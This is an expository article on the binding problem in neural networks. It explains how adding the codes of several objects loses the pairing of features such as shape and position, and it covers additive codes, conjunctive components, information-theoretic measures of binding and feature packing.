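# The binding problem in distributed neural representations

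## Features, objects and two ways of coding them

In artificial neural networks, the binding problem is the problem of keeping track of which features belong to which object. A network may represent a red square through activity for "red" and activity for "square", and a blue circle in the same way. It can then represent all four features at once without encoding that the square is red. Whether this happens depends on how the network codes each object and how those codes combine when several objects appear together.

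### Units, features and scenes

An artificial neural network is a series of layers, each holding a list of numbers. The network computes each number from the previous layer, usually by taking a weighted sum and then applying a simple function, such as one that turns negative results into zero. Each number is called a unit or, by loose analogy with the brain, a neuron. Training adjusts the weights but normally not the length of each list, which designers choose beforehand. When the network processes a photograph, each layer holds a pattern of numbers, which researchers call the layer's representation of the photograph. A code is the rule that connects the contents of the input with this pattern. The simplest illustrations use units that are either on or off, though units in real networks take graded values.

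An attribute is a way in which objects can differ, such as shape, and a value is one setting of it, such as square. A feature is a single value that a network represents, such as "square", "red" or "top". *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finite list of features and treats each object as a subset of that list, so "red smooth cube" is an object and "red" alone is a feature. It requires that no two objects have the same subset. Two identical red cubes on one table would break this rule, so location often has to count as a feature. A scene is the set of objects present in one input.

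Definitions of an object vary. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) uses cohesion as a key criterion for physical objects. By this criterion, whatever comes away together when someone grabs a piece and pulls is one object. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses the word more broadly, to include spoken words, remembered things, categories and goals. Whether something is an object or a feature also depends on the level of description. In an example from Huang and colleagues, "human" is a feature alongside "chimpanzee" and "gorilla", but an object when the features are "mammal" and "bipedal". Any statement about binding therefore presupposes a choice of features and objects.

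### One unit per object, or shared units

Suppose a network has to represent one object, which has one of ten shapes and sits in one of ten positions. There are 100 possible objects. The most direct scheme, called a local code, uses 100 units, one for each possible object, so "square at position 3" and "square at position 4" have separate units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast this with a distributed code, in which each object is a pattern over several units and each unit serves many objects. Here 20 units are enough, ten for the shapes and ten for the positions. "Square at position 3" switches on the square unit and the unit for position 3, and the square unit takes part in the codes of ten different objects.

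The 20-unit code is also disentangled, meaning that separate units stand for separate attributes. Distributed codes need not be disentangled. If the 100 objects are numbered from 1 to 100 and each number is written in binary, seven on-off units are enough, since seven binary digits can form 128 patterns. No unit in that code stands for a shape or a position. Olah (2023) makes the same comparison in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note that shares its title with the 1986 chapter. His example has 16 coloured shapes, for which four units are enough. The drawback he identifies is that a later layer that takes a weighted sum of those four units cannot, in general, pick out all the objects of one colour.

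| Code for the 100 objects | Units | Units on for one object | Cost of an eleventh shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 100 | 1 | 10 new units |
| Distributed, disentangled | 20 | 2 | 1 new unit |
| Distributed, binary numbering | 7 | 1 to 6 | no new units, 10 new arbitrary patterns |

A disentangled code can spread a feature across many units. "Square" may correspond to a fixed mixture of their activity, which researchers describe as a direction in the space of all possible activity patterns. The code is still disentangled if shape and position have separate directions.

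The 20-unit disentangled code needs fewer units than the local code, and the saving grows with each attribute. Adding a third attribute with ten values brings the local code to 1,000 units and the disentangled code to 30. The larger advantage is that the disentangled code can reuse its units. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2015) gives the example of a system that has learned squares and triangles and then encounters a circle. With a disentangled code, its position units work for the circle at once because they don't depend on shape. A local code has units for "square at the top" and "triangle at the top", and neither can represent a circle at the top.

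An example from Hinton and colleagues illustrates this reuse. A network learns that chimpanzees like onions by slightly changing many of the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". The pattern for "gorilla" includes many of the same units, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections fall mostly on the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions stays attached to the units that distinguish chimpanzees. In a local code, the change would affect only the chimpanzee unit, and extending it to gorillas would require an extra mechanism, such as one that lets activity spread between units for related concepts.

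New concepts are also difficult for local codes, because each one needs a spare unit that already has suitable connections. According to the chapter, in a collection of a million units, each with random connections to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit connects to all six members of a particular set is about one in a million. A distributed code needs only a new pattern over its existing units. Sharing units has a drawback even when the network handles one object at a time. If the task is to memorise facts about unrelated items, the spill-over from one to another is an error, usually called interference.

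Unlike sharing alone, disentangling gives shape its own units, so a later layer can read the shape without learning how it looks in every position. Greff and colleagues point to evidence that this reduces the number of examples a network needs and improves its performance on later tasks.

### Adding the codes of several objects

A scene usually contains more than one object, but the 20-unit code has only one set of shape units and one set of position units. The simplest way for a network to represent several objects is superposition, which adds their codes together in the same units. A square at position 3 and a circle at position 7 switch on four units: square, circle, 3 and 7. A square at position 7 and a circle at position 3 switch on the same four. The local code distinguishes the two scenes because each of its 100 units stands for one shape at one position, and each scene switches on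 a different pair of units.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the internal activity of trained networks means, use "superposition" in a different sense. Olah applies it to networks that store more features than they have neurons, which is possible when only a few features are active at a time. "Feature packing" is a clearer name for this. The 20-unit code has one unit for every feature, so it involves no feature packing, but it still loses the pairing of shapes with positions once two objects are present.

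Networks superpose codes because a layer has a fixed number of units and computes weighted sums, which add contributions from different parts of the input. The number of units is the same whether the scene holds one object or nine, and a separate copy of the feature units for each object would multiply the layer's size and require a way to assign objects to copies. Many image networks also pool, averaging the activity across all positions in the image into one short vector. Transformers, the networks behind most current language and vision models, work on a set of vectors called tokens, which in vision usually stand for patches of the image, and often include a summary token that gathers information from the others. Huang and colleagues note that CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, and related methods often feed only the summary token or the pooled average into the training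 objective. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, instead take in the full set of patch tokens.

Binding is the representing of which features belong to the same object, and Huang and colleagues give it a measurable form. They describe a scene by two lists. The feature list F records which features occur anywhere in the scene, and the object list O records which of the possible objects are present. Anyone who knows O can work out F, but F often leaves O open. The binding information in a network's activity Z is the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about O:

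I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the object list, in bits, before observing the network's activity Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If every scene contains one square and one circle, one red and the other blue, with both pairings equally likely, then H(O) is exactly one bit. The feature list is the same every time, so it removes none of that uncertainty. A layer that registers both colours and both shapes perfectly, and nothing more, contains no binding information about these scenes. In richer scenes the feature list does narrow down the possible objects, and for those cases the paper also subtracts I(F; Z), the information Z holds about the features alone.

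The measure shows how much information a summary can lose in a trained network. Huang and colleagues gave DINOv2-Large, an image model from Meta, pictures that each contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes (eight colours times eight shapes). They trained small decoders, known as probes, to identify from the model's activity which of the 64 were present. The uncertainty about which were present was 39.9 bits. The best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from the summary token, and another probe recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the full set of patch tokens. These figures are lower bounds, since a better probe might recover more, and they do not show whether the model itself uses the information.

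A system makes a binding error when it reports a combination of features that no single object in the scene has, although the features are present in different objects. People also make these errors when they see a display too briefly, and psychologists call the result an illusory conjunction.

### Where the term comes from

The term "binding problem" also refers to several other questions. Neuroscientists ask how the brain combines an object's colour, shape and motion when partly separate areas process them, and the commentary *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* is part of an ongoing dispute over whether the visual system faces such a problem at all. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* deals with how words fill their places in the structure of a sentence, and *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding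 Problem* concerns the unity of conscious experience. The question here is whether the activity of an artificial network represents which features go together.

Rosenblatt (1961), the psychologist who devised the perceptron, an early trainable network, raised this question before it was called the binding problem. He proposed an experiment with one pair of output units for triangle or square and another pair for top or bottom, and asked what would happen when both shapes appeared at once. He predicted that a perceptron with feedback from its outputs would settle on a consistent description of one shape and ignore the other. The theorist Christoph von der Malsburg explains in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* that the word "binding" comes from logic and rule-based systems, where a variable binds to a value. He was interested in the idea that neurons in the brain that code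 features of the same object are linked by firing in synchrony. According to his *The What and Why of Binding* (1999), Legéndy in 1970 and Milner in 1974 had mentioned this idea before he formulated it in general terms in 1981. He also coined the term "superposition catastrophe" for the fusing of several objects' features into one indistinct whole.

Hinton and colleagues were using the phrase "the binding problem" for artificial networks by 1986. Their example was two dots in a plane, with one group of units coding horizontal coordinates and another coding vertical ones. The activity, they wrote, "does not specify what goes with what". In 2015, Greff and colleagues offered two explanations for why the network literature had long given binding little attention. First, popular image benchmarks showed one object at a time, and speech benchmarks mostly had one speaker with little background noise,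 so a network could treat everything else as noise to ignore. Second, faster processors had made convolutional networks practical, and these keep the features of well-separated objects apart by repeating the same detectors all over the image. They proposed sorting pixels into groups by how well they predict one another, so that a distributed code has to describe only one group at a time.

In their 2020 survey, Greff and colleagues turned this into a research programme, dividing the problem into segregation (carving raw input into objects), representation (keeping the features of different objects apart inside the network) and composition (using the resulting objects to draw inferences). They also made the much stronger claim that the inability to bind information flexibly was the underlying reason the neural networks of the time generalised less well than people.

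## The shape-and-position example

The smallest example of this loss needs four units, two for shape and two for position. In von der Malsburg's version, one unit responds to a triangle anywhere in the image and another to a square anywhere. A third responds to any object in the upper half, and a fourth to any object in the lower half. The table lists the units in that order, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

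| Scene | Triangle | Square | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle at the top | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Square at the bottom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both of these objects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle at the bottom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Square at the top | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both of these objects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the four objects has its own pattern, so the code works perfectly for one object at a time. With two objects the patterns add:

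(1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)

(1,0,0,1) + (0,1,1,0) = (1,1,1,1)

Both scenes contain a triangle, a square, something at the top and something at the bottom. The four units correctly represent these features but not which shape is where.

A network can reuse a square unit across positions because the unit responds the same way everywhere, but for the same reason its response doesn't indicate where the square is. Von der Malsburg points out that this ambiguity arises whenever a system represents "what" and "where" separately and each representation generalises over the other.

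### A reader for "square at the top"

Suppose a later unit, the reader, has to signal when a square is in the upper half of the image. In the usual neural-network solution, as von der Malsburg describes it, the reader responds when the square unit and the top unit are active together. A simple reader adds those two activities and fires when the total reaches 2. This works for single objects, because the total is 2 for a square at the top, 1 for a square at the bottom or a triangle at the top, and 0 for a triangle at the bottom.

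The four objects form six different pairs, and the reader gives the right answer for five of them. It fails when a triangle is at the top and a square is at the bottom. The triangle switches on the top unit and the square switches on the square unit, so the reader fires although there is no square at the top, which is a binding error. Training on images of single objects would never expose this fault.

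Readers for the other three combinations have the same weakness. When all four feature units are on, all four readers fire, including two for objects that are absent. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022), which describes a system for visual reasoning puzzles, calls such absent objects "ghost" memories.

### Why a better reader does not help

The reader above is crude, but adding a rule that it must stay silent when all four units are on would not eliminate its errors. The reader would then be right about the triangle at the top with the square at the bottom, but wrong about the square at the top with the triangle at the bottom.

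Every other rule has the same problem. A reader that takes only these four numbers receives (1,1,1,1) in both scenes, so it produces the same output in both, whether it is one unit or a network with a hundred layers. A reader that includes some randomness still gives each answer with the same probability in both. Since "there is a square at the top" is true of one scene and false of the other, any reader that is always right about one scene is always wrong about the other. If the scenes are equally common, its accuracy on them is 50%, which is chance. If one scene is nine times as common as the other, a reader that always assumes the common one reaches 90%, but it would do just as well without the four units.

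The measure of binding that Huang and colleagues use makes the limit on training exact. Suppose that a reader assigns probabilities to the possible object lists O, given the activity Z, and that training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which penalises the reader for giving a low probability to the true answer. They prove that

loss = H(O | Z) + D

where D measures how far the reader's probabilities are from the best ones available given Z. Training the reader can reduce D, at best to zero. It cannot change H(O | Z), the uncertainty that the code leaves, because that depends on the code and on how often each scene occurs. If only the two ambiguous scenes occur, equally often, H(O | Z) is one bit. A perfectly trained reader reaches that floor by giving each scene a probability of one half. Huang and colleagues describe information that a model has lost in this way as "irrecoverable even with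 the optimal decoder".

The argument covers only readers that have no other input. A reader connected to an earlier layer, where the two objects still occupy different places, can tell the scenes apart. Training can also change the four units, and von der Malsburg says that this is how layered networks avoid the problem in practice. Long training creates units for the particular combinations that a task needs and suppresses the connections that would cause errors. He objects that a single image already contains the grouping, but the network does not use it and has to recover it from the statistics of many images. In his view, the network therefore learns slowly and is limited to one context.

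### Scenes that stay clear, and units that count

Two objects are ambiguous in this code only when they differ in both shape and position. If there is a triangle at the top and another at the bottom, the square unit is off, so both objects must be triangles. If a triangle and a square are both at the top, the bottom unit is off, so both objects must be at the top. The ambiguity doesn't matter for tasks that ignore which shape is where, such as checking whether the image contains a square.

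With more than two objects, it matters whether a unit's value is the number of objects with its feature or only marks that the feature is present. When two objects share a feature, plain addition gives its unit a value of 2, while a unit that only marks presence stays at 1. The table compares the two methods.

| Objects present | Counting units | Presence units |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle top, triangle bottom | (2,0,1,1) | (1,0,1,1) |
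| Triangle top, square top | (1,1,2,0) | (1,1,1,0) |
| Triangle top, square bottom | (1,1,1,1) | (1,1,1,1) |
| Triangle bottom, square top | (1,1,1,1) | (1,1,1,1) |
| Triangle top, triangle bottom, square top | (2,1,2,1) | (1,1,1,1) |
| All four objects | (2,2,2,2) | (1,1,1,1) |

If all four presence units are on, seven sets of objects fit: the two ambiguous pairs, any three of the four objects (four sets), and all four together. With counting units, each object adds 2 to the total across the four units, so a total of 4 means there are two objects, which leaves only the two ambiguous pairs.

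Presence units lose much more information than counting units when scenes vary freely. If each of the four objects is present or absent with equal probability, independently of the others, there are 16 equally likely scenes and the uncertainty H(O) is 4 bits. Presence units produce the all-on pattern in 7 of these scenes, and that pattern leaves log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, unresolved. The average loss over all scenes is about 1.23 bits. Counting units leave one bit unresolved in 2 of the 16 scenes, an average loss of 0.125 bits.

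Counting also lets a better reader avoid some errors. A triangle at the top, a triangle at the bottom and a square at the bottom give the counts (2,1,1,2). The simple reader for "square at the top" adds the 1 for square and the 1 for top, and fires wrongly. But no other set of the four objects gives those counts, so a reader that uses all four numbers can get this scene right.

That depends on there being no duplicates. Two triangles at the bottom and one square at the top also add up to (2,1,1,2). Huang and colleagues use a definition of an object that excludes duplicates, but duplicates are hard to rule out here because "top" and "bottom" are coarse positions and each half of an image has room for several triangles. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* makes a related point about models that compute with long vectors, under the heading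 "star + star = 2 star". Adding the codes of two identical stars gives twice the code of one star. The sum preserves the number of stars, but the two can stay distinct in it only if their codes differ, for instance because each includes a size. Presence units would not preserve even the number.

### What Rosenblatt used the example for

Rosenblatt originally used the example for a different purpose. He presented it as Experiment 15 in a chapter on selective attention in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), repeating a passage from his 1961 report. His basic perceptron had three layers: sensory units that received the image, association units that were each connected to some of the sensory units, and response units that gave the output. Earlier in the book, he listed the perceptron's deficiencies, including too little "analytic ability", by which he meant the ability to separate the essential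 parts of a complex scene. He considered this the least understood of the remaining problems.

He gave the example of adding a million digits. A perceptron that has to respond to the whole sequence at once must be able to represent all 10^1,000,000 possible sequences. A system that attends to one digit at a time and keeps a running total needs only about 10^8 states. Experiment 15 was a first step towards a network that could attend to one part of its input.

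The training images were squares and triangles of equal area in every position. The four units were two pairs of outputs. The first pair coded triangle as (1,0) and square as (0,1), and the second coded top as (1,0) and bottom as (0,1). The tests were the same two scenes as above. In von der Malsburg's version, the four units are detectors that all switch on together. Rosenblatt's training instead makes each output in a pair turn off when the other should be on, so a square pushes the triangle output down about as much as a triangle pushes it up. For a simpler case with two stimuli and two outputs, he wrote that a network without feedback might equally well give any of the four on-off combinations.

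His remedy was to add feedback connections from every output unit to every association unit, half of them, chosen at random, excitatory and the other half inhibitory. Which association units are active therefore depends on the outputs as well as on the image. Suppose the scene has a triangle at the top and a square at the bottom, and the shape outputs settle first, on "triangle", which makes the output state (1,0,0,0). Three of those four values match (1,0,1,0), the state in which the network learned to respond to triangles at the top. Only one matches (0,1,0,1), the state for squares at the bottom. The association units now active overlap more with those trained for the triangle, so the signal for "top" outweighs the signal for "bottom" and the network moves to (1,0,1,0). If "square" had come first, the same process would have led to "bottom".

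Rosenblatt reached this prediction by qualitative reasoning. Which object the network described would depend on chance factors, such as the amount of earlier training or momentary noise. Experiment 16 added a second input for sound, so that a spoken word could determine which object the network described. Given the word "square", the network would output the shape and position of the square, and given "top", it would describe whatever was at the top.

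This is consistent with the ambiguity of the four-unit code, because the feedback acts on association units that still receive the image, and the two figures occupy separate places there. If the network had only the pattern (1,1,1,1), it would have no basis for pairing the triangle with "top" rather than "bottom". The outputs also end up describing only one object, which four units can do without ambiguity, so a network of this kind would have to report two objects one after the other. Von der Malsburg argued more broadly from the example that the brain needs a mechanism to group active feature cells by object and stop illusory combinations from triggering responses.

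### The "superposition catastrophe" and the size of the example

Von der Malsburg's term "superposition catastrophe" names both the cause, the adding of codes, and the result. He traces the term to his 1987 chapter, but Greff and colleagues' 2020 survey and *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) cite a 1986 work of his instead. Greff and colleagues call the combined code an "indiscriminate bag of features". According to the 2021 survey, researchers once saw the catastrophe as a reason to believe that neural networks could not represent structures built from smaller ones.

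A local code, with one unit for each combination of shape and position, would remove the ambiguity in this example without adding units, so one could object that the example is too simple to support such conclusions. Two shapes and two positions allow only four possible objects, so both codes need four units. Greff and colleagues mention this solution in their 2015 paper, but it avoids extra units only at this size, since a local code grows much faster than a distributed one.

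Von der Malsburg agrees that the example is "deceptively simple" and thinks its simplicity hides how hard the problem is. Realistic objects have many elementary features, so binding has to pick out large groups of units. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten units from a thousand, and no brain or network could set aside a unit, or a separately wired group of units, for each one.

He also argues that the ambiguity can arise with a single object. Position-independent detectors for the parts of a shape also lose the arrangement of those parts. An L and a T each consist of one vertical and one horizontal stroke, so a code that registers only the strokes is the same for both letters.

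This reply is a strong argument against giving every combination its own unit, but a weaker one against a network that needs only a modest number of combinations, since that network can learn units for those and ignore the rest. Von der Malsburg accepts that all neurons respond to combinations of some kind, but he claims that the number of combinations grows faster than the number of neurons, so some combinations will always lack a neuron. Hummel and Holyoak, quoted in the 2020 survey by Greff and colleagues, wrote in 1993 of an "inherent tradeoff between distributed representations and systematic bindings". The size of this tradeoff in a particular network depends on the codes it adds, because a sum is ambiguous only when different collections of objects produce the same total.

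## When adding codes together loses the pairing

For two objects, an equation states exactly when both possible pairings give the same total. Let f(s, p) be the list of unit values that a network produces for one object with shape s at position p, and let the code of a scene be the sum of the codes of its objects. Take a scene with shape s1 at position p1 and shape s2 at position p2, and another in which the two shapes have exchanged positions. The two scenes collide, meaning that they have the same code, exactly when

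f(s1, p1) + f(s2, p2) = f(s1, p2) + f(s2, p1)

Let Δ be the summed code for the first scene minus the summed code for the second. In the four-unit code, Δ is zero in every unit, so the two sums are the same and don't show which features were paired. In a local code, Δ is 1 in the units for the first scene's two objects and −1 in the units for the second scene's two objects, so the sums always differ.

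### Additive codes collide on every swap

Moving one term across each way turns the condition into

f(s1, p1) − f(s2, p1) = f(s1, p2) − f(s2, p2)

In words, replacing shape s2 with shape s1 changes the code by the same amount at both positions. A code has this property for all shapes and positions exactly when it is additive, which means that it consists of a shape part plus a position part:

f(s, p) = a(s) + b(p)

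One direction of the proof is immediate. If the code is additive, both pairings add up to a(s1) + a(s2) + b(p1) + b(p2). For the other direction, suppose that every swap collides, and choose any shape s0 and any position p0 as reference points. Applying the collision condition to the shapes s and s0 and the positions p and p0 gives

f(s, p) = f(s, p0) + [f(s0, p) − f(s0, p0)]

The first term depends only on the shape and the bracket only on the position, so they can serve as a(s) and b(p).

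Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, prove the equivalent result for any number of attributes: a set of codes is a sum of parts if and only if the difference between two codes does not depend on the values that the two objects share. They also connect this result to a strict definition of disentanglement, in which each attribute has its own part of the space and exchanging the values of one attribute is a linear operation on that part alone. Any code that meets this definition is additive, which makes it the worst case for binding, because the sum of two objects' codes stays the same whenever the objects swap values of an attribute.

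Trager and colleagues show that an additive code for ten shapes and ten positions occupies at most 19 dimensions, however many units it has, while a local code for the same 100 objects occupies 100. The regularity that keeps the additive code small also lets different sets of objects add up to the same pattern, which loses the pairing. But it makes the code's units reusable too, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that models need codes of this form to recognise new combinations of familiar values.

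Mixing the attributes within each unit does not solve the problem by itself. If every unit takes a weighted sum of the original four, each responds partly to shape and partly to position, but both pairings still produce the same mixture of (1,1,1,1). Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), who studied how monkeys keep the value of an offer attached to its side of a screen, add in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* that nonlinear responses to each separate attribute do not help either. If a group of neurons responds to value and to side in ways that simply add up, a high offer on the left with a low one on the right produces the same average activity as the reverse, even if the response to value is nonlinear.

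The same arithmetic limits models that compare images with captions. CLIP scores a caption by scaling the caption's vector and the image's vector to length one, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. If the scaled caption vectors are additive in colour and shape, then for any image

score(red square) + score(blue circle) = score(red circle) + score(blue square)

For an image of a red square and a blue circle, at least one wrong caption must therefore score as high as one of the right ones, however well the image vector records the pairing. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, say that a model recognises objects only if every object in the scene scores higher than every absent one. A model with additive captions fails this test on this image. In probability terms, Trager and colleagues say that caption vectors are additive if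 and only if the model treats colour and shape as independent, given the image. If such a model gives red, blue, square and circle a probability of one half each, it must give "red circle" the same 25% as "red square".

### The part of the code that keeps the pairing

Any code for shape and position can be split into a shape part, a position part and a remainder that depends on the combination of the two. Johnston and colleagues call this remainder the conjunctive part. The shape and position parts cancel in Δ, so only the conjunctive part can distinguish the two pairings.

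Without noise, any conjunctive part, however small, is enough to preserve the pairing. Suppose the four-unit code gains a fifth unit, with value 0.1 when there is a square at the top and 0 otherwise. A triangle at the top with a square at the bottom now gives (1,1,1,1,0), and the other pairing gives (1,1,1,1,0.1). A decoder that measures the fifth unit exactly can always tell them apart.

With noise, the size of Δ matters. If each unit has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the two pairings are equally likely, the best decoder chooses the pairing whose code is closer to the activity it receives. Its probability of choosing the wrong one is

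Φ(−|Δ| / 2σ)

where |Δ| is the distance between the two codes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% when |Δ| is zero, about 16% when |Δ| is 2σ and about 2.3% when it is 4σ. With σ = 0.1, the fifth unit above reduces the error rate only from 50% to 31%. Johnston and colleagues use the same expression to derive a rate of misbinding, their term for binding errors. It depends on the conjunctive part and the noise, so making the shape and position parts stronger does not reduce it.

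Johnston and colleagues then looked for a conjunctive part in recordings of 929 neurons from five reward-related brain regions of macaques choosing between two gambles. A model with an interaction between value and side fit best for 10% to 19% of the neurons, depending on the region. They predicted misbinding rates from the distances between the average responses, rather than by counting errors, and the predicted rates were below chance in four of the five regions. The theory also predicts that the larger the conjunctive part is, the worse a decoder trained on the value of left-hand offers does on right-hand ones.

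People make similar errors when they recall several items from memory, sometimes reporting a feature of the wrong item. *A Probabilistic Palimpsest Model of Visual Short-term Memory* (Matthey, Bays and Dayan, 2015) reports that these errors are absent in some experiments but make up as much as 30% of all errors in others when there is a lot to remember. The paper's model stores every item in one shared population of units and produces these errors when the codes are not conjunctive enough.

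The codes in trained image models also seem to have a conjunctive part. Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each object by averaging CLIP's vectors over many two-object scenes that contain it. They estimated a vector for each single value, such as a colour, in the same way. Sums of object vectors explained 92% of the variance in CLIP's vectors for captions and 84% for images, while sums of single-value vectors explained 84% and 71%. So CLIP's code for a scene is roughly the sum of its object codes, and each object code is mostly, but not entirely, the sum of the codes for its values.

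The remainder is small, but it contains the pairing. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the single-value vectors from the image vectors, a probe's accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for values but only from 96% to 85% for objects. Subtracting the object vectors instead reduced the accuracy for objects to 1%. In an untrained network, subtracting the single-value vectors reduced object accuracy only from 71% to 66%, which suggests that nonlinear layers produce some conjunctive response before any learning. Uselis and colleagues also found that multiplying the vectors of an object's values, as product codes do, describes how their own trained models bind.

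### Counting the scenes that fit one sum

An additive code with more objects and attributes leaves many more than two possibilities. Suppose that a scene contains n objects, each with d attributes, and that no two objects share a value of any attribute. The sum then shows n shapes, n colours and so on, each present once. To build a scene that fits, list the shapes in a fixed order and assign a colour to each one, which can be done in n! ways (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Each further attribute again allows n! assignments, independently of the others. The number of compatible scenes is therefore

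(n!)^(d − 1)

| Objects | 2 attributes | 3 attributes | 4 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| 4 | 24 | 576 | 13,824 |
| 5 | 120 | 14,400 | 1,728,000 |

The same number appears in optimisation, in the problem of matching items from several lists at the lowest cost. *A New Approach to Population Sizing for Memetic Algorithms* (2010) gives it as the number of feasible solutions when the lists are of equal length.

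If a scene has five objects with three attributes each, and all the scenes compatible with the code are equally likely, a reader has one chance in 14,400 of guessing the whole scene. The code would need another 13.8 bits to remove the ambiguity. But the reader has one chance in five of guessing a single pairing, such as the colour of the square.

The formula assumes that units count objects. Presence units leave more possibilities, such as the seven in the four-unit example. The formula also assumes that the objects differ in every attribute. If the scene contains two triangles and a square at three positions, the possible scenes differ only in where the square is, so there are three instead of six. If all the objects are red, there is only one way to assign the colours.

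The sum leaves the pairing ambiguous only when two objects differ in both attributes, which happens more often when each attribute has more possible values. Two objects with random shapes and positions differ in both a quarter of the time if there are two shapes and two positions, but 81% of the time if there are ten of each. In practice, some of the scenes that match a given sum are more likely than others. A network that has learned from photographs that bananas are usually yellow can often guess the right pairing for a banana and a tomato, though it will be wrong about a red banana beside a yellow tomato.

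### Measuring how much of the pairing a code contains

Counting collisions works for codes that someone has written down, but researchers cannot list a trained network's codes this way. Huang and colleagues use a measure that applies to any network, the binding information I(O; Z), which is how much observing the activity Z reduces uncertainty about the object list O.

Part of this reduction can come from the features alone. If Z shows that the scene contains a triangle, something at the top and nothing else, the object must be a triangle at the top, and no binding was necessary. This is why Huang and colleagues also subtract I(F; Z), the information that Z holds about the feature list F. The result is the information that Z gives about the objects when the features are already known:

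I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

The subtraction works because O determines F, so I(O; Z) equals the information that Z holds about O and F together. By the chain rule for mutual information, that total is the sum of I(F; Z), the information about F, and I(O; Z | F), the information about O once F is known.

The four-unit example shows why both measures are useful. Suppose there are six equally likely scenes: each of the four objects alone, and the two ambiguous pairs. The uncertainty H(O) is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The four presence units distinguish the single objects but respond identically to the two pairs. One scene in three is a pair, and one bit of uncertainty remains for each pair, so H(O | Z) is about 0.33 bits and I(O; Z) is about 2.25 bits. By this measure the code contains 87% of the binding information.

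But the four presence units are the feature list itself, so I(F; Z) is also 2.25 bits and the difference is zero. The code therefore supplies none of the 0.33 bits that the features leave undetermined. The table compares this code with a single unit that is on whenever there is a square at the top.

| Code | I(O; Z) | I(F; Z) | I(O; Z \| F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four presence units | 2.252 | 2.252 | 0 |
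| One unit for "square at the top" | 0.918 | 0.585 | 0.333 |
| All five units | 2.585 | 2.252 | 0.333 |

The single unit alone gives little information about which of the six scenes is present, since it is off in four of them. Combined with the features, it determines how they are paired, the only thing they leave open.

Both measures depend on how often each scene occurs. If the two ambiguous pairs make up 1% of scenes and the rest show single objects, the presence units contain 99.5% of the binding information, although they are no better at distinguishing the pairs. I(O; Z | F) is still zero, so it is the better guide here.

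A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a code can distinguish swapped pairs. In the earlier set of 16 equally likely scenes, knowing which features are present leaves an average of about 1.23 bits of uncertainty about the scene. Counting units supply 1.10 of those bits, or 90%, because they reveal how many objects there are, but they don't distinguish the two ambiguous pairs. A test of binding should therefore include scenes with the same number of objects and the same features, paired differently.

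Huang and colleagues also prove that I(O; Z | F) cannot increase from one layer to the next if each layer computes its activity only from the layer before. Later layers can make the pairing easier to read but cannot restore pairing information that an earlier sum has lost. The measure requires a fixed list of discrete features, so researchers have to divide a continuous attribute such as position into steps.

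### Feature packing is a different problem

Feature packing can also make a network confuse features, but for another reason. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so when features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. A readout for one feature then also picks up some of the activity of others. This is called interference.

A single unit can represent two features if a positive value means that one is present and a negative value means that the other is. One nonlinear readout responds only to positive values and another only to negative values. Both are correct as long as the features never occur together, but when they do, the values cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as the features become rarer, such readouts recover both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves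 at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

The four-unit code, like the 20-unit one, loses the pairing even though it involves no packing, because its four features have four perpendicular directions. More units would remove interference, but an additive code with a thousand units would still lose the pairing.

The reverse also happens: a code can pack features and keep the pairing. Suppose that two units represent the four objects as follows:

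- triangle at the top: (1,0)
- square at the bottom: (0,1)
- triangle at the bottom: (−1,0)
- square at the top: (0,−1)

Treating each whole object as a feature, this code packs four features into two dimensions. The table shows what happens when it adds them.

| Scene | Sum |
|---|---|
| Triangle at the top, square at the bottom | (1,1) |
| Triangle at the bottom, square at the top | (−1,−1) |
| Triangles at the top and bottom | (0,0) |
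| Squares at the top and bottom | (0,0) |
| All four objects | (0,0) |
| No objects | (0,0) |

The two-unit code puts the two pairings that the four-unit code confuses as far apart as its sums can be. In the six-scene example, every scene has its own sum, so the two units contain all 2.58 bits. But the two-unit code confuses two triangles with two squares, and either pair with an empty image, which the four-unit code never does. Over all 16 possible scenes, it leaves an average of one bit unresolved, compared with 0.125 bits for the four counting units. It mainly loses information about which features are present.

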